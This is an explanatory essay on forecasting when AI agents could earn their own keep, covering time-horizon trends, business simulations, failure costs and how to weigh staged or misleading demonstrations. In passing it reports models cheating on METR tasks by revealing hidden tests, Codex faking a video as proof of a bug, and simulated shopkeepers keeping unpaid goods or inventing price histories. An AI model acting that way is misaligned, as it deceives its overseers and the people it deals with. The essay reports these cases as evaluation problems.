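These are some of the horizons in METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026), which used 228 tasks, plus a later one for Claude Opus 4.6:

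| Model | 50% time horizon | Confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 (first version) | 3.5 minutes | 1.6 to 6.9 minutes |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 1 hour | 32 minutes to 1.8 hours |
| GPT-5 | 3.6 hours | 2 to 8 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 5.3 hours | 2.8 to 12 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 12 hours | 5.3 to 66 hours |

METR revised its tasks in November 2026. Citing The Information, Faisal (2026) reports in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* that GPT-6 Astra can finish tasks that take a person about a work week. He also reports that the length of tasks AI can finish has been doubling about every 3.6 months. That is roughly a tenfold increase each year.

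The doubling time depends on where the fit starts. In January 2026 METR got 196 days using models since 2019, 131 days using those since 2023, and 89 days using those since 2024. These imply that the horizon grows 3.6, 7 and 17 times a year, respectively. The long-run rate implied a horizon of a little under 20 hours by the end of 2026. In a forecast that January, Ajeya Cotra set her median higher, at 24 hours, in case the recent speed-up was real, and her 80th percentile at 40 hours. Seven weeks later, in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (2026), she considered that forecast much too conservative because Opus 4.6 had already reached about 12 hours. GPT-6 Astra's horizon of about a work week is close to her 80th percentile, though METR measured it on the revised tasks.

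Long horizons are also hard to measure. Of the 31 tasks in the January set that take a person eight hours or more, METR had timed people on only five and used estimated times for the rest. It warned that values above 16 hours were unreliable on those tasks. The full title of its November report, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), includes the phrase "getting harder to measure". In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, the blogger ErnestScribbler (2026) reran the analysis, allowing for uncertainty in the human times. The doubling time never moved by more than 10%, but a systematic error in the human times could shift every horizon by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. The doubling time could also be wrong if METR's stronger professionals tended to get the harder tasks, a possible bias that remains untested.

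Cheating also makes measured time horizons uncertain. When METR (2026) tested GPT-5.6 Sol before its release, the model found ways to reveal one task's hidden tests and, in another task, extracted hidden code containing the expected answer. Its detected cheating rate was the highest of any public model METR had tested with the same basic agent software, and its measured horizon depended heavily on how METR treated the cheating attempts.

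A deeper problem is that one doubling may not be as hard as the next. Nguyen and Fithian estimated how hard each task is for AI directly from which models solved it. Difficulty hardly rose between tasks of 2 minutes and tasks of 30 minutes, then climbed steadily. Going from 3 minutes to 30 was therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. They do not dispute that horizons have grown exponentially. Lewis (2026), in *General capability*, objects more broadly that no existing measure of AI capability has units of equal size the way the Celsius scale does. If so, even a perfectly straight line on METR's chart doesn't show that AI capability is improving at a steady rate.

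### Turning the trend into a date

With a constant doubling time, the calculation is short:

time to wait = doubling time × log₂(required horizon / present horizon)

The time horizon an agent needs to support itself by running a shop depends on whether the work is one long task or many short ones. METR counts a thousand separate one-hour problems as a one-hour task done a thousand times, and much of a shopkeeper's work consists of short jobs such as answering an email or reordering stock. If the work can be treated as a series of such jobs, a horizon of a few hours might be enough. The best models have already passed that level, so something else, such as reliability or a lack of customers, would have to explain why no agent has reached the milestone. But if the business needs a plan that stays coherent while suppliers fail and fashions change, the required horizon could be months or years.

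The table starts from a 40-hour horizon on November 20, 2026, and uses a 2,000-hour work year. The levels are illustrative.

| Required horizon | Doubling every 3.6 months | Doubling every 7 months |
|---|---|---|
| One month of work (160 hours) | June 2027 | January 2028 |
| One year of work | July 2028 | March 2030 |
| Ten years of work | July 2029 | February 2032 |

The choice of horizon level affects the forecast date more than the statistical uncertainty in the fit does. METR's confidence interval for the doubling time since 2023 runs from 107 to 161 days, a range that moves the date for the one-year level by ten months. With the doubling time held at 131 days, raising the level from one month to ten years moves the date by 30 months. An error in the present horizon by a factor of 2.3 has a smaller effect than either, because it is only 1.2 doublings, or a little over four months at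 the current pace.

The forecaster can account for these uncertainties by putting weights on the rows and columns. Suppose the three levels get 20%, 40% and 40%, the faster doubling time gets 60%, and the slower one gets 40%. AI reaches the one-month level by the end of 2028 at either speed, which adds 20%. It reaches the one-year level by then only at the faster speed, which adds 0.4 × 0.6, or 24%. The remaining level adds nothing, so the total probability is 44%. If the forecaster also thinks there is a 25% chance that no horizon on software tasks would be enough by itself, the total falls to 33%. These weights are invented, but someone who quotes only the July 2028 date from the middle of the table is also choosing weights without stating them.

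### The AI Futures Model

The AI Futures Project has built the most detailed models of this kind. In April 2025 it published AI 2027, a scenario in which AI becomes superintelligent in 2027, along with a model for the arrival of a "superhuman coder", an AI that could do an AI researcher's job 30 times as fast and 30 times as cheaply. One of the model's two methods extended METR's trend from an 80% horizon of 15 minutes, doubling every 4.5 months. Two of the forecasters disagreed widely on the horizon a superhuman coder would need. Nikola Jurkovic chose 1.5 months, and Eli Lifland chose 10 years. Those horizons are 6.3 doublings apart, which is 28 months at a constant rate.

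The forecasters gave roughly 40% probability to a constant doubling rate and another 40% to a curve on which each doubling takes 10% less time than the one before. On this curve, the first doubling takes 4.5 months, the second about 4, and the third about 3.6. Infinitely many doublings take 4.5/0.1, or 45, months in total, so the horizon becomes infinite in less than four years. Without counting any speedup in research from AI, the horizon reaches Jurkovic's level after 29 months and Lifland's only eight months later, at 37.

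A computational physicist who went through the code in 2025 objected that the data had almost no effect on this curve. A model starting with a horizon of one nanosecond would also pass every finite level within 45 months, after which the formula gives complex numbers. One reader tried a starting horizon of 15 nanoseconds in the full simulation, and the most likely arrival date was still mid-2026, although the median was 2035. The physicist accepted that a curve can be useful over a short range even if it breaks down later, but wanted strong evidence for choosing this one and thought there was little.

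One of their arguments even supported the opposite conclusion. They had reasoned that growth was probably speeding up because companies were releasing models sooner after training them. But if those delays have been shrinking, the models were finished further apart than they were released, so the true growth was slower. They had also treated the 10% reduction as certain, though it was one of the most influential numbers in the model.

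Lifland checked the critique for factual errors before it came out. He disagreed with the critic about method but accepted some of the points. He agreed to drop the argument about release delays, and his revised model treated the 10% as uncertain. These changes fixed the easier problem, but a forecaster still has to decide how likely doublings are to get faster, and the past trend gives little help with that.

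The group's later AI Futures Model predicts when an "Automated Coder" will arrive, meaning an AI so useful that the leading AI company would rather fire its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding. The model projects effective compute, which is training compute adjusted for better algorithms, until it reaches the amount required for an Automated Coder. At first the group set that amount using time horizons. By August 2026, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026), in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, thought this method had "huge weaknesses". Nobody knew which time horizon corresponded to an Automated Coder, or whether any finite one did, and people strongly disagreed about how much the time-horizon trend would accelerate.

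They added two other ways to set the requirement: AI company revenue, and coding uplift, which is how many times faster AI makes the companies' software engineers. Uplift is their favourite. A simplified version assumes that uplift minus 1 grows exponentially, since an uplift of 1 means no help at all. Kokotajlo's median estimates were an uplift of 2 at present, a doubling time of 5 months, and an uplift of 20 for an Automated Coder. Going from 1 to 19 takes 4.2 doublings, or 21 months, which gives May 2028. Changing one input at a time shows what the new measure gains and loses:

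| Input changed | Arrival |
|---|---|
| None | May 2028 |
| Required uplift 32 instead of 20 | September 2028 |
| Doubling time 3.5 months instead of 5 | November 2027 |
| Present uplift 1.2 instead of 2 | May 2029 |

The required level now matters much less, but the present value is harder to estimate. A METR study found an uplift of 1.04 to 1.2, which METR thought was too low because people who expected AI to help were less willing to take part. An internal Anthropic survey in April 2026 gave an average of 4, but employees may well overestimate how much AI helps them. Kokotajlo used the rise in such surveys to estimate the growth rate, reasoning that a constant bias would largely cancel out.

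All three methods gave similar dates, which Lifland and colleagues found somewhat encouraging. The agreement would be more reassuring if different people had chosen the inputs. The forecasts also assume that companies move as fast as technically feasible. An Automated Coder works inside an AI company, with colleagues and a budget, so its arrival date is only indirect evidence about an agent that has to find its own customers.

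### Vending-Bench 2

Andon Labs' *Vending-Bench 2* is closer to that milestone. A model runs a simulated vending machine in San Francisco for a year, starting with $500. It searches the internet for suppliers, orders stock by email, moves deliveries from storage to the machine and sets prices. Sales depend on the price, weather, season and day of the week. The location costs $2 a day, and the run ends early if the model can't pay this fee on more than ten consecutive days.

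Andon Labs, which also runs real vending machines, made this version harsher than its first. Some suppliers quote absurd prices or try to switch the goods after a deal. Deliveries arrive late, reliable suppliers go out of business, and unhappy customers demand refunds. A run takes 3,000 to 6,000 messages. The score is the bank balance at the end of the year, averaged over five runs. The table of September 2026 begins:

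| Model | Average final balance |
|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | $15,515 ± $1,074 |
| Claude Opus 5 | $11,182 ± $2,094 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | $10,937 ± $1,181 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | $9,619 ± $1,338 |
| Grok 4.6 | $9,047 ± $1,604 |

The table predates Claude Fable 5.2, which came out in November. Five runs per model are too few to reliably rank the two Claude models, whose averages differ by $245. GPT-6 Astra's lead of $4,333 is much larger.

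Andon Labs fitted a straight line through the record-setting models and found a gain of $822 a month. The fit is close (an R² of 0.95, where 1 is perfect), but a series of records can only go up, so a line will usually fit it well. If the gain continued, the best balance would be about $25,400 in September 2027. Chinese models are about 111 days behind but gain $1,047 a month by the same method, so the two lines cross in October 2027. Any two lines with different slopes cross somewhere, so this is weak evidence that Chinese models will take the lead.

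The balance leaves out the cost of running the model, which a self-supporting agent would have to pay. Andon Labs charts that cost separately, using each provider's prices. A model writes 60 to 100 million tokens (the short pieces of text that models process) in a run. GPT-6 Astra made about $15,015 beyond its initial $500, so it would roughly break even if its total computing cost were $150 to $250 per million tokens written, depending on how many it wrote.

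As an illustration, suppose the model writes 80 million tokens at $25 per million, which costs $2,000. If it also sends 4,500 messages and rereads 60,000 tokens of notes and history each time, at $5 per million, that adds $1,350. The net profit is then about $11,700. With the same bill, GPT-5.6 Terra, tenth in the table with $7,343, would still make about $3,500. At prices like these, the leading models passed break-even in the simulation some time ago. There is therefore no obvious higher threshold to use in projecting the trend of $822 a month, and the main uncertainty is how much of the profit models could make outside the simulation.

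### The cost of a success

An agent that sells its work job by job has another problem, which is that it pays for its failures too. In 2025 the philosopher Toby Ord showed that METR's results roughly fit a constant risk of failure for each hour of task length, like the decay of a radioactive atom. If a model succeeds half the time on tasks of length h, it then succeeds a quarter of the time on tasks twice as long, and 1 time in 64 on tasks six times as long. Gus Hamilton later reanalysed the data and found that the risk falls as a task goes on. Ord thought Hamilton was probably right. Both versions fit one formula:

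chance of success = 2 to the power −(t/h)ᵏ

A constant risk means k = 1. Hamilton's curve, called a Weibull curve, has k of about 0.6. Since 6 to the power 0.6 is about 2.9, the model on this curve succeeds at the longest of these tasks about 1 time in 8.

If every attempt at a task has the same chance p of success, the average number of attempts needed is 1/p. Suppose, for illustration, that h is 10 hours, an attempt costs $10 for each hour the job would take a person, and customers pay $60 for each of those hours.

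| Length of job | Customer pays | Cost per success, constant risk | Cost per success, k = 0.6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 hours | $300 | $71 | $79 |
| 10 hours | $600 | $200 | $200 |
| 20 hours | $1,200 | $800 | $572 |
| 40 hours | $2,400 | $6,400 | $1,970 |
| 60 hours | $3,600 | $38,400 | $4,570 |

With a constant risk, the agent loses money on any job longer than 26 hours, or 49 hours with Hamilton's curve. Cheaper computing raises these limits less than a longer horizon does. Halving the cost of an attempt raises the first limit to 36 hours, while doubling the horizon raises it to 52.

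Splitting a job into pieces can make it much cheaper. If the 60-hour job divides into six 10-hour pieces, each takes two attempts on average, and the whole job costs $1,200 instead of $38,400. But someone has to check each piece before the next one starts, and many jobs don't divide so cleanly. An undivided job needs checking too. At $50 per check, finding the one good result for the 60-hour job adds $3,200 with a constant risk and about $380 with Hamilton's curve. An agent that can't tell good work from bad may send the failures to customers and have to refund them.

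Retrying also helps less than the table suggests if the same jobs fail every time. METR found that, on tasks that take a person 90 minutes to 3 hours, GPT-5 always succeeded at about a third, always failed at another third, and had mixed results on the rest. Retrying the tasks it always fails adds costs without earning anything. An agent that recognised which jobs it was good at could avoid most of these costs, so its profit may depend as much on choosing jobs and knowing when to give up as on its average success rate.

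### Simulated skill and real work

METR's tasks have clear instructions and automatic scoring, which most paid work lacks. METR found that agents did worse on messier tasks, and that their results dropped substantially when people judged the work as a whole. Its November 2026 update included some tasks that require judgement. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), models had to design new tests of AI, and METR's staff considered none of the designs useful. Even so, METR rated newer models such as Claude Opus 5.5 "borderline above the bar" on this work, and models from a year earlier "clearly below the bar".

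Company data suggest a large gap between models' time horizons on benchmarks and on real work. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compared benchmark horizons with those that OpenAI and Google reported for their own internal work. At 80% success, the benchmark horizons were 33 times as long as OpenAI's and 41 times as long as Google's for the same models. For the best models of September 2026, Naam put the benchmark horizon at 26.7 hours, 133 times OpenAI's figure, which implies a horizon of about 12 minutes on OpenAI's internal work. He also found that this internal horizon had grown much more slowly since June than the forecasts implied.

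Naam did not use METR's own measurements of these models. He converted their scores on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks, into time horizons, and the conversion could be inaccurate. Some of the tasks that employees gave the models may also have been impossible. Even so, an error large enough to explain a factor of 33 seems unlikely, and a separate test supports the same conclusion. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, gave six models real tasks from Epoch AI, and none met the standard Epoch sets for its employees, not even the two with the highest scores on the index.

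With an 80% horizon of 12 minutes and the same prices as before, the agent's longest profitable job would shrink from 26 hours to about an hour and a half if the risk is constant, or from 49 hours to about six and a half hours with Hamilton's curve. The agent could still make money on short jobs if it found enough of them and customers trusted it.

A profit on Vending-Bench 2 should only modestly raise the probability that self-supporting agents will arrive by the end of 2028, because simulated customers are easier to satisfy than real ones. Suppose the chance of such a profit by September 2026 is 90% if this milestone will be met and 60% if it will not. The likelihood ratio is then 1.5, which raises a 10% prior to 14%. These numbers are invented, and trials with real shops, where customers can haggle, complain or stay away, are a better guide to the 60% figure than any simulated score.

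### Whether the trend will bend

METR found that an exponential fitted its data up to March 2025 much better than a straight line or a hyperbola, which rises to infinity at a fixed date. It did not use an S-shaped curve, which levels off, because growth had shown no sign of slowing. But the early part of an S-shaped curve looks just like an exponential, so small differences in the data can lead to very different estimates of where it levels off. The exponential's good fit so far is therefore weak evidence about when growth will slow.

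Forecasters have to rely on their views about what drives the trend. In *METR Time Horizons*, from early 2026, one forecaster attributed the recent speed-up to reinforcement learning, which trains models by rewarding successful attempts. Companies had been rapidly increasing their spending on it from a low base. Once that spending made up a sizable share of their computing budgets, it could no longer grow so much faster than the total, so the forecaster expected progress to slow in 2026 or 2027.

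AI may also speed up its own development. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports METR's finding that capabilities at Anthropic had been advancing about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025 (confidence interval about 1.3 to 3 times). METR thought that AI's own contribution to research probably explained most of the increase, and saw no bottleneck that would stop it from growing.

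Suppose the time horizon keeps doubling every 3.6 months until it reaches one month of work in June 2027. If each doubling then takes 7 months, it reaches one year of work in August 2029. If each takes 1.8 months, it gets there in January 2028. These dates are 19 months apart, but every measurement before June 2027 would be the same in both cases.

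## Demonstrations of success, including misleading ones

A benchmark score usually averages many attempts, whereas a demonstration is one or a few attempts that somebody chose to show. A demonstration can reveal things that benchmarks miss, such as whether an agent can deal with a landlord. But viewers seldom learn how many other attempts failed, what people did off camera or what an editor cut. The task may have been easier than claimed, a business shown succeeding may have faltered a month later, or the answer may already have been published. Each of these makes the demonstration more likely to appear even if the AI lacks the ability, which moves the likelihood ratio toward 1.

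### Selection of successes

Suppose 200 people each set up an AI agent to sell things online. No agent is reliably capable, but each has a 1% chance of a profitable year through luck. The chance that at least one makes a profit is 1 − 0.99²⁰⁰, or 87%. Anyone who makes a profit posts their financial results online, and the others post nothing. If agents were reliably capable, somebody would almost certainly post a success, so the likelihood ratio for seeing one is only 100/87, or about 1.15. Seeing one would raise a 10% prior that agents are capable to 11%.

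A single attempt that someone announces in advance is much stronger evidence. If a capable agent succeeds half the time and an incapable one still has its 1% chance of luck, a success has a ratio of 50 and raises the same prior to 85%. The table uses the same illustrative success rates throughout:

| Attempts | Chance of at least one success if agents are capable | Chance if they are not | Likelihood ratio | A 10% prior becomes |
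|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 1% | 50 | 85% |
| 5 | 97% | 4.9% | 20 | 69% |
| 20 | almost 100% | 18% | 5.5 | 38% |
| 200 | almost 100% | 87% | 1.2 | 11% |

Usually the forecaster doesn't know which row applies. Suppose the success is equally likely to have been the only attempt or the best of 200. If agents are capable, the chance of seeing a success is the average of 50% and 100%, or 75%. If they are not, it is the average of 1% and 87%, or 44%. The ratio is 1.7, which raises a 10% prior to only 16%. A reasonable suspicion of many unreported failures therefore removes most of the demonstration's weight as evidence, even if there were none.

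### The Devin video

In March 2024 the start-up Cognition AI released Devin, a coding agent billed as the first AI software engineer. According to TweakTown's *World's 'first AI software engineer' fails 85% of its assigned tasks*, Cognition then uploaded a video, "Devin's Upwork Side Hustle", in which it essentially claimed that Devin could make money by doing jobs on the freelancing site Upwork. An agent that could do that reliably would be close to supporting itself financially.

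Carl Brown, a veteran developer who runs the YouTube channel Internet of Bugs, went through the video in April and found that Devin had not done the job the customer advertised. Much of its apparent progress was fixing bugs in files it had created itself, which weren't in the customer's code. prog.world's *Devin AI* also points to a search visible in the video as a sign that Cognition had picked a job to suit Devin. Brown still thought that what Devin did was "kind of impressive", but he objected to the promise that viewers would watch Devin get paid for work. Futurism's *Blame Devin* quotes him calling that promise "just a lie".

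The video also gave little sense of how slow Devin was. Brown and the research group Answer.AI both found that Devin took far longer than a human coder. It completed 3 of 20 tasks in Answer.AI's trial. ITPro's *The world's first AI software engineer isn't living up to expectations* notes that outside researchers could not reproduce the results Cognition had shown.

An agent that succeeds at 15% of tasks has a 96% chance of completing at least one in 20. Cognition could therefore probably have made an honest video of Devin finishing some job, but it would have been almost as poor a guide to whether Devin could reliably complete paid work. Answer.AI's count is far more informative, because if Devin had been able to do half of such tasks, the chance of three or fewer successes in 20 would have been about 0.1%. The count applies only to Devin as it was then, on the tasks Answer.AI chose, so it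 is weak evidence about coding agents in 2026.

AI systems can stage demonstrations too. In *Agentic test processes, LLM benchmarks, and other notes on agentic coding*, Luu describes asking OpenAI's coding agent Codex which change to a program had introduced a bug, and then asking for a video as proof. The video convincingly showed the feature working before the change and failing after it. When Luu repeated the steps by hand, the bug did not behave that way. Codex had built an artificial browser environment to fake the result, though its next answer was correct.

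### Andon Labs' shop and café

Andon Labs, which makes Vending-Bench 2, has put AI agents in charge of a shop in San Francisco and a café in Stockholm. Its co-founder Lukas Petersson says the businesses have no human "decision-makers", but people still do the physical work. Fortune (2026) reported that Andon Labs formally employs the shop's two full-time workers and guarantees their pay.

Human help can also affect decisions that appear to be the agent's own. Stan (2026), in *An AI store manager just fired its first human worker*, reported that a shop's agent, Luna, had dismissed someone who was late for 17 of 23 shifts. Luna had written a policy on lateness but forgotten it, and someone had to remind it before it acted. The story is therefore better evidence of a memory problem that would matter in any long-running business than of the ability to manage staff independently that the headline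 alone would suggest.

The café opened in mid-April 2026 with a budget of just over $21,000, managed by an agent called Mona that runs on Google's Gemini. Reporters drew opposite conclusions from roughly the same few weeks. On May 12, Landymore (2026), in *Researchers Put Google Gemini in Charge of an Entire Coffee Shop*, reported that the agent was driving the café out of business. Three days later, PYMNTS published *Andon Labs Handed an AI a Café and Business Boomed* (2026).

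The word "boomed" was based on two weeks' revenue of 44,000 kronor (about $4,700), before rent, wages and ingredients. That figure may include two unusual deals. One customer paid $952 for 300 free-coffee vouchers, and a start-up paid $317 to have a pastry named after it for three months. If both payments arrived in those two weeks, they made up 27% of the revenue, and the café still had to supply most or all of the coffee. Some customers probably came mainly because an AI was in charge.

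The pessimistic reading was also premature. The Atlanta Journal-Constitution's *The barista is human but an AI agent runs this experimental Swedish cafe* (2026) reported more than $5,700 in sales and less than $5,000 left of the original budget, but much of the money had gone on one-time setup costs. After a month, a café that will eventually make money can look much like one that never will, so neither headline should have changed a forecast much.

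In September, *Andon Labs が Pion を公開した理由* (technews, 2026), a Japanese summary of Andon Labs' own account, reported that the café and the shop were still losing money, partly because of high rents and wages. On November 12, *Mona, the AI running a Stockholm café, still can’t turn a profit* (Tuutti, 2026) reported that the café had fewer than 10 purchases on most days. On many of those days, the cost of running the model alone matched or exceeded revenue. The café took in about $330 a day in its first two weeks. Ten purchases at an illustrative $8 each would bring in $80 a day, so a forecaster who extrapolated from the opening sales would have overestimated later revenue about fourfold.

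The opening weeks were better evidence for narrower claims. Mona read the lease, listed tasks by priority, secured permits, advertised for staff and hired two baristas. Those are real steps toward running a business, and a viewer could verify most of them by visiting the café.

Andon Labs also published Mona's mistakes. According to its first post about the café, quoted in *Our AI started a cafe in Stockholm* (Willison, 2026), Mona ordered 120 eggs for a kitchen with no stove and 22.5 kg of canned tomatoes for sandwiches that needed fresh ones. The baristas put such purchases on a shelf they called the "Hall of Shame". A company that reports its mistakes is more believable when it reports a success, because it would probably have reported a failure too.

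Success at an easier task can also mislead. According to technews, Andon Labs found that by the end of 2025 the best models could run real vending machines at a profit. Running a café is harder, since it also needs baristas. Running a simulated vending machine is easier than running a real one, partly because misconduct has fewer consequences. Andon Labs' *Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and Grok 4.7 on Vending-Bench* (2026) gives GPT-6 Sol an average final balance of $14,428 over all six runs, so the result doesn't depend on picking the best one. However, GPT-6 Sol kept goods it had not paid for, and Claude Opus 5.5 invented price histories to use against suppliers. Real suppliers would eventually respond to such conduct by stopping deliveries or suing.

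### Claude Mythos and interested sources

In April 2026 Anthropic announced that its model Claude Mythos Preview was a leap in finding and exploiting weaknesses in software. It considered the model too dangerous for general release and gave it to selected organisations, through Project Glasswing, to secure their own software. Anthropic had an interest in impressing people, and most outsiders could not test the model. In *What should we take from Anthropic’s (possibly) terrifying new report on Mythos?*, Marcus quoted one sceptic who suspected it was overhyped and wanted to know what role humans had played.

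A motive to exaggerate lowers an announcement's likelihood ratio toward 1, but it doesn't make the announcement evidence against the claim. The forecaster has to rely mostly on other evidence.

*Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overstated?* says the main dispute is whether older models could do much the same things. Rob Wiblin of the careers organisation 80,000 Hours made an alarmed video about Mythos soon after the announcement. He later put the chance that people had overstated the model's abilities at 50/50 in *Have Mythos' cyber capabilities been overstated?*.

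Epoch AI's *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) reviewed the public evidence in June and reached different conclusions about the two skills. Anthropic's claim of a leap was right for exploiting known weaknesses. Combining about 15 benchmarks for this skill, the review found Mythos Preview about seven months ahead of the trend, with a 90% confidence interval of 3 to 13 months. Claims that OpenAI's GPT-5.5 was just as good were often based on results from an early version of Mythos Preview, or on tests where both models scored close to the maximum.

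The evidence on finding weaknesses was harder to interpret. Serious vulnerabilities reported at 21 organisations rose to 142% above their 2025 level in April and 262% above it in May. But Project Glasswing provided up to $100 million in credits for using the model, and older models might have found many of the same flaws with that much funding. The start-up AISLE claimed that even some small open models could recognise several of the vulnerabilities Anthropic had showcased. Recognising a flaw is easier than searching a large program for one, so this claim doesn't settle whether other models could have found the same flaws.

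A test on curl, a widely used code library, was a fairer comparison because curl's maintainers had reportedly already checked it with several AI tools. Mythos Preview found one minor vulnerability and raised four false alarms. Epoch AI concluded that older models were already very good at finding weaknesses, and that Mythos Preview probably improved on them by raising fewer false alarms and better judging which flaws were serious.

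Independent tests were stronger evidence than the announcement, but they also had limits. AISI, the UK government's AI Security Institute, found that Mythos Preview could exploit weakly secured systems, and left testing against hardened and actively defended ones for later. On Cooling Tower, one of AISI's simulated networks, Mythos Preview completed the whole attack in 3 of 10 attempts, and no other model tested completed it.

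The number of attempts matters a great deal. Suppose a forecaster is deciding whether a model's true success rate on the network is 30% or 5%. In ten attempts, the chance of at least one success is 97% at the higher rate and 40% at the lower, so a forecaster who learns only that the model has succeeded should use a likelihood ratio of 2.4. The chance of exactly three successes is 27% at the higher rate and 1% at the lower, so a forecaster who knows that three of the ten attempts succeeded can use a ratio of about 25.

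### Updating when a demonstration proves false

Suppose a forecaster gives a company a 10% chance of having an agent that can support itself. The company shows a demonstration with a likelihood ratio of 5, which raises the probability to 36%. Later a former employee reveals that staff did the work. The forecaster should first remove the demonstration's effect, which brings the probability back to 10%. Whether it should go any lower depends on how often a company with a capable agent would stage a demonstration anyway. These illustrative probabilities show why:

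| | Honest demonstration | Staged demonstration | No demonstration |
|---|---|---|---|
| The agent is capable | 40% | 10% | 50% |
| The agent is not capable | 0% | 10% | 90% |

Until the staging is exposed, outsiders cannot tell the demonstration from an honest one. The chance of seeing either kind is 50% if the agent is capable and 10% if it is not, so the likelihood ratio is 5. After the staging is exposed, only the chance of a staged demonstration matters. That chance is the same whether or not the agent is capable, so the ratio is 1 and the forecast returns to 10%.

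Now suppose a capable company would stage a demonstration only 5% of the time, because it would usually have a real success to show. Its chance of an honest demonstration is 45%, so the original ratio is still 5. But a company whose agent doesn't work is now twice as likely to stage one. Once the demonstration is exposed as staged, the ratio is 1/2 and the probability falls to 5%. Applying that 1/2 to the 36% would be a mistake, because the result, 22%, would still include the increase for a success that never happened.

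A company with a capable product may still stage a demonstration, perhaps because its marketing team doesn't trust a live run or the deadline comes before the engineers are ready. Luu's experience with Codex is a small example, in which Codex faked its evidence and then found the right answer on the next try. A forecaster who counts a staged demonstration as evidence against capability therefore needs a specific reason to think that a capable developer would have had an honest one ready, and annoyance at the deception isn't such a reason.

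An accusation of staging can also be wrong. Under the table's assumptions, the agent is certainly capable if the demonstration was honest and has a 10% chance of being capable if it was staged. If the forecaster is 90% sure that it was staged, the probability that the agent is capable is 0.9 × 10% plus 0.1 × 100%, or 19%. Further investigation should then move this estimate toward 10% or 100%.

Exposing a misleading demonstration can affect a forecaster's trust in the company's next demonstration much more than it affects an industry-wide forecast. Suppose the company has a 50% chance of showing a success if it has one, and the forecaster raises the chance that it would show one without having it from 10% to 40%. The likelihood ratio for its next demonstration then falls from 5 to 1.25. But whether any developer will have a self-supporting agent by the end of 2028 hardly depends on whether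 one start-up faked a video in 2024. A forecaster who had raised that probability because of the Devin video should have undone the increase, then treated Answer.AI's trial as separate evidence.

A forecaster can easily undo an increase only if they wrote down the ratio. Suppose an unrelated failed trial, with a ratio of 1/2, had already lowered the forecast from 36% to 22%. Dividing the odds by the demonstration's ratio of 5 removes its effect but keeps the effect of the failed trial, which gives 5%. Resetting the forecast to its original 10% would lose the evidence from the trial.

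### The Erdős claim and over-correction

In October 2025 Kevin Weil, then a vice president at OpenAI, posted that GPT-5 had found solutions to ten previously unsolved Erdős problems, which are among the more than a thousand questions posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős. Thomas Bloom, who runs the website that catalogues them, objected that his site lists a problem as open when he personally doesn't know of a solution. GPT-5 had found solutions in published papers that Bloom had missed, and Weil deleted the post.

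GPT-5 had shown that it was good at searching the mathematical literature, which is useful but not the ability Weil claimed. Many people mocked the announcement, but it didn't show that AI was far from solving open problems. In January 2026 the mathematician Terence Tao reported that AI tools had solved Erdős problem 728 more or less by themselves, after some feedback on a first attempt, and that nobody knew of an earlier solution. By the end of November, AI had helped settle both the Navier–Stokes problem and the Riemann hypothesis.

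Suppose, using invented probabilities, that before Weil's post a forecaster gave a 20% chance that AI would solve a famous open problem by the end of 2026. The post had a likelihood ratio of 4, which raised the forecast to 50%. When Bloom explained the mistake, the forecast should have gone back to about 20%, but a forecaster embarrassed at having believed the post might have cut it to 5%. If Tao's report also had a likelihood ratio of 4, it would raise the 20% forecast to 50% but the 5% forecast to only 17%. Once AI solved such a problem, the squared errors would be 0.25 and 0.68, and the difference would come entirely from over-correcting.

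There was little reason to go below 20%. The lack of a genuine solution in October 2025 was some evidence about GPT-5, but the forecast covered more than a year of later models. Weil's mistake also came from misunderstanding what "open" meant on a website, and someone working with a much more capable model could have made it too.

Selection matters less when luck is very unlikely to produce the result, as with the proof of the Riemann hypothesis. A shop can have a profitable month by luck, but a model has essentially no chance of producing a valid proof of the hypothesis that way. One proof that passes checking would establish that the model can find one, even if it had failed a thousand times first, though the failures would still matter for estimating the cost. There was also little risk that an obscure paper already contained a proof, because mathematicians had been looking for one for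 more than 160 years. Many Erdős problems, by contrast, attract so little attention that a published solution can go unnoticed.

### Checks that raise a demonstration's weight

No demonstration needs to pass every check, but each of these removes a particular way in which the same result could appear without the ability:

- Prior announcement: the developer names the task, budget and deadline before starting, so that a failure would also become public.
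- A count of all attempts: the developer reports failures alongside successes. Andon Labs' *Make Me a Million-Bench*, for instance, lists AI-run businesses that lost money and sold nothing.
- Full logs: the record includes timestamps, costs and every human message. It would reveal a reminder like the one Luna needed, or hours of work that an edited video leaves out.
- Independent repetition: outsiders run the system on tasks they choose, as Answer.AI did with Devin.
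- A search for existing answers: a specialist checks whether the solution is already in print or might have been in the model's training data.
- A comparison at equal cost: an older model, or a person, gets the same budget. This is what the evidence on finding software vulnerabilities lacked.
- A longer period with full accounts: a business continues after the publicity fades, and the owner reports costs as well as sales.

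The absence of an easy check is also evidence. In the first version of the staging example, suppose that 60% of honest demonstrations come with full logs, but only 10% of staged ones do, because convincing logs are hard to fake. A demonstration with logs then has a likelihood ratio of 25 and raises a 10% prior to 74%. One without logs has a ratio of 2.8 and raises it to 24%. So a company that could easily publish its logs but chooses not to makes its demonstration less convincing, even if nobody finds anything wrong with it.

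## Failed attempts and null results

A null result is a test or attempt that did not show the capability someone was looking for. AI agents that run businesses have produced many. On December 5, 2026, Andon Labs published results from fifteen real businesses run by three of the strongest models available, and all fifteen lost money. How much this should lower a forecast for the self-supporting agent depends mainly on how likely a capable agent would have been to profit under the same conditions.

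### Power

The power of a test is the probability that it would have shown the capability if it were there. A capable agent therefore fails the test with probability 1 − power, which is the top half of the likelihood ratio:

likelihood ratio of a null result = (1 − power) / (chance of a null result if the capability is absent)

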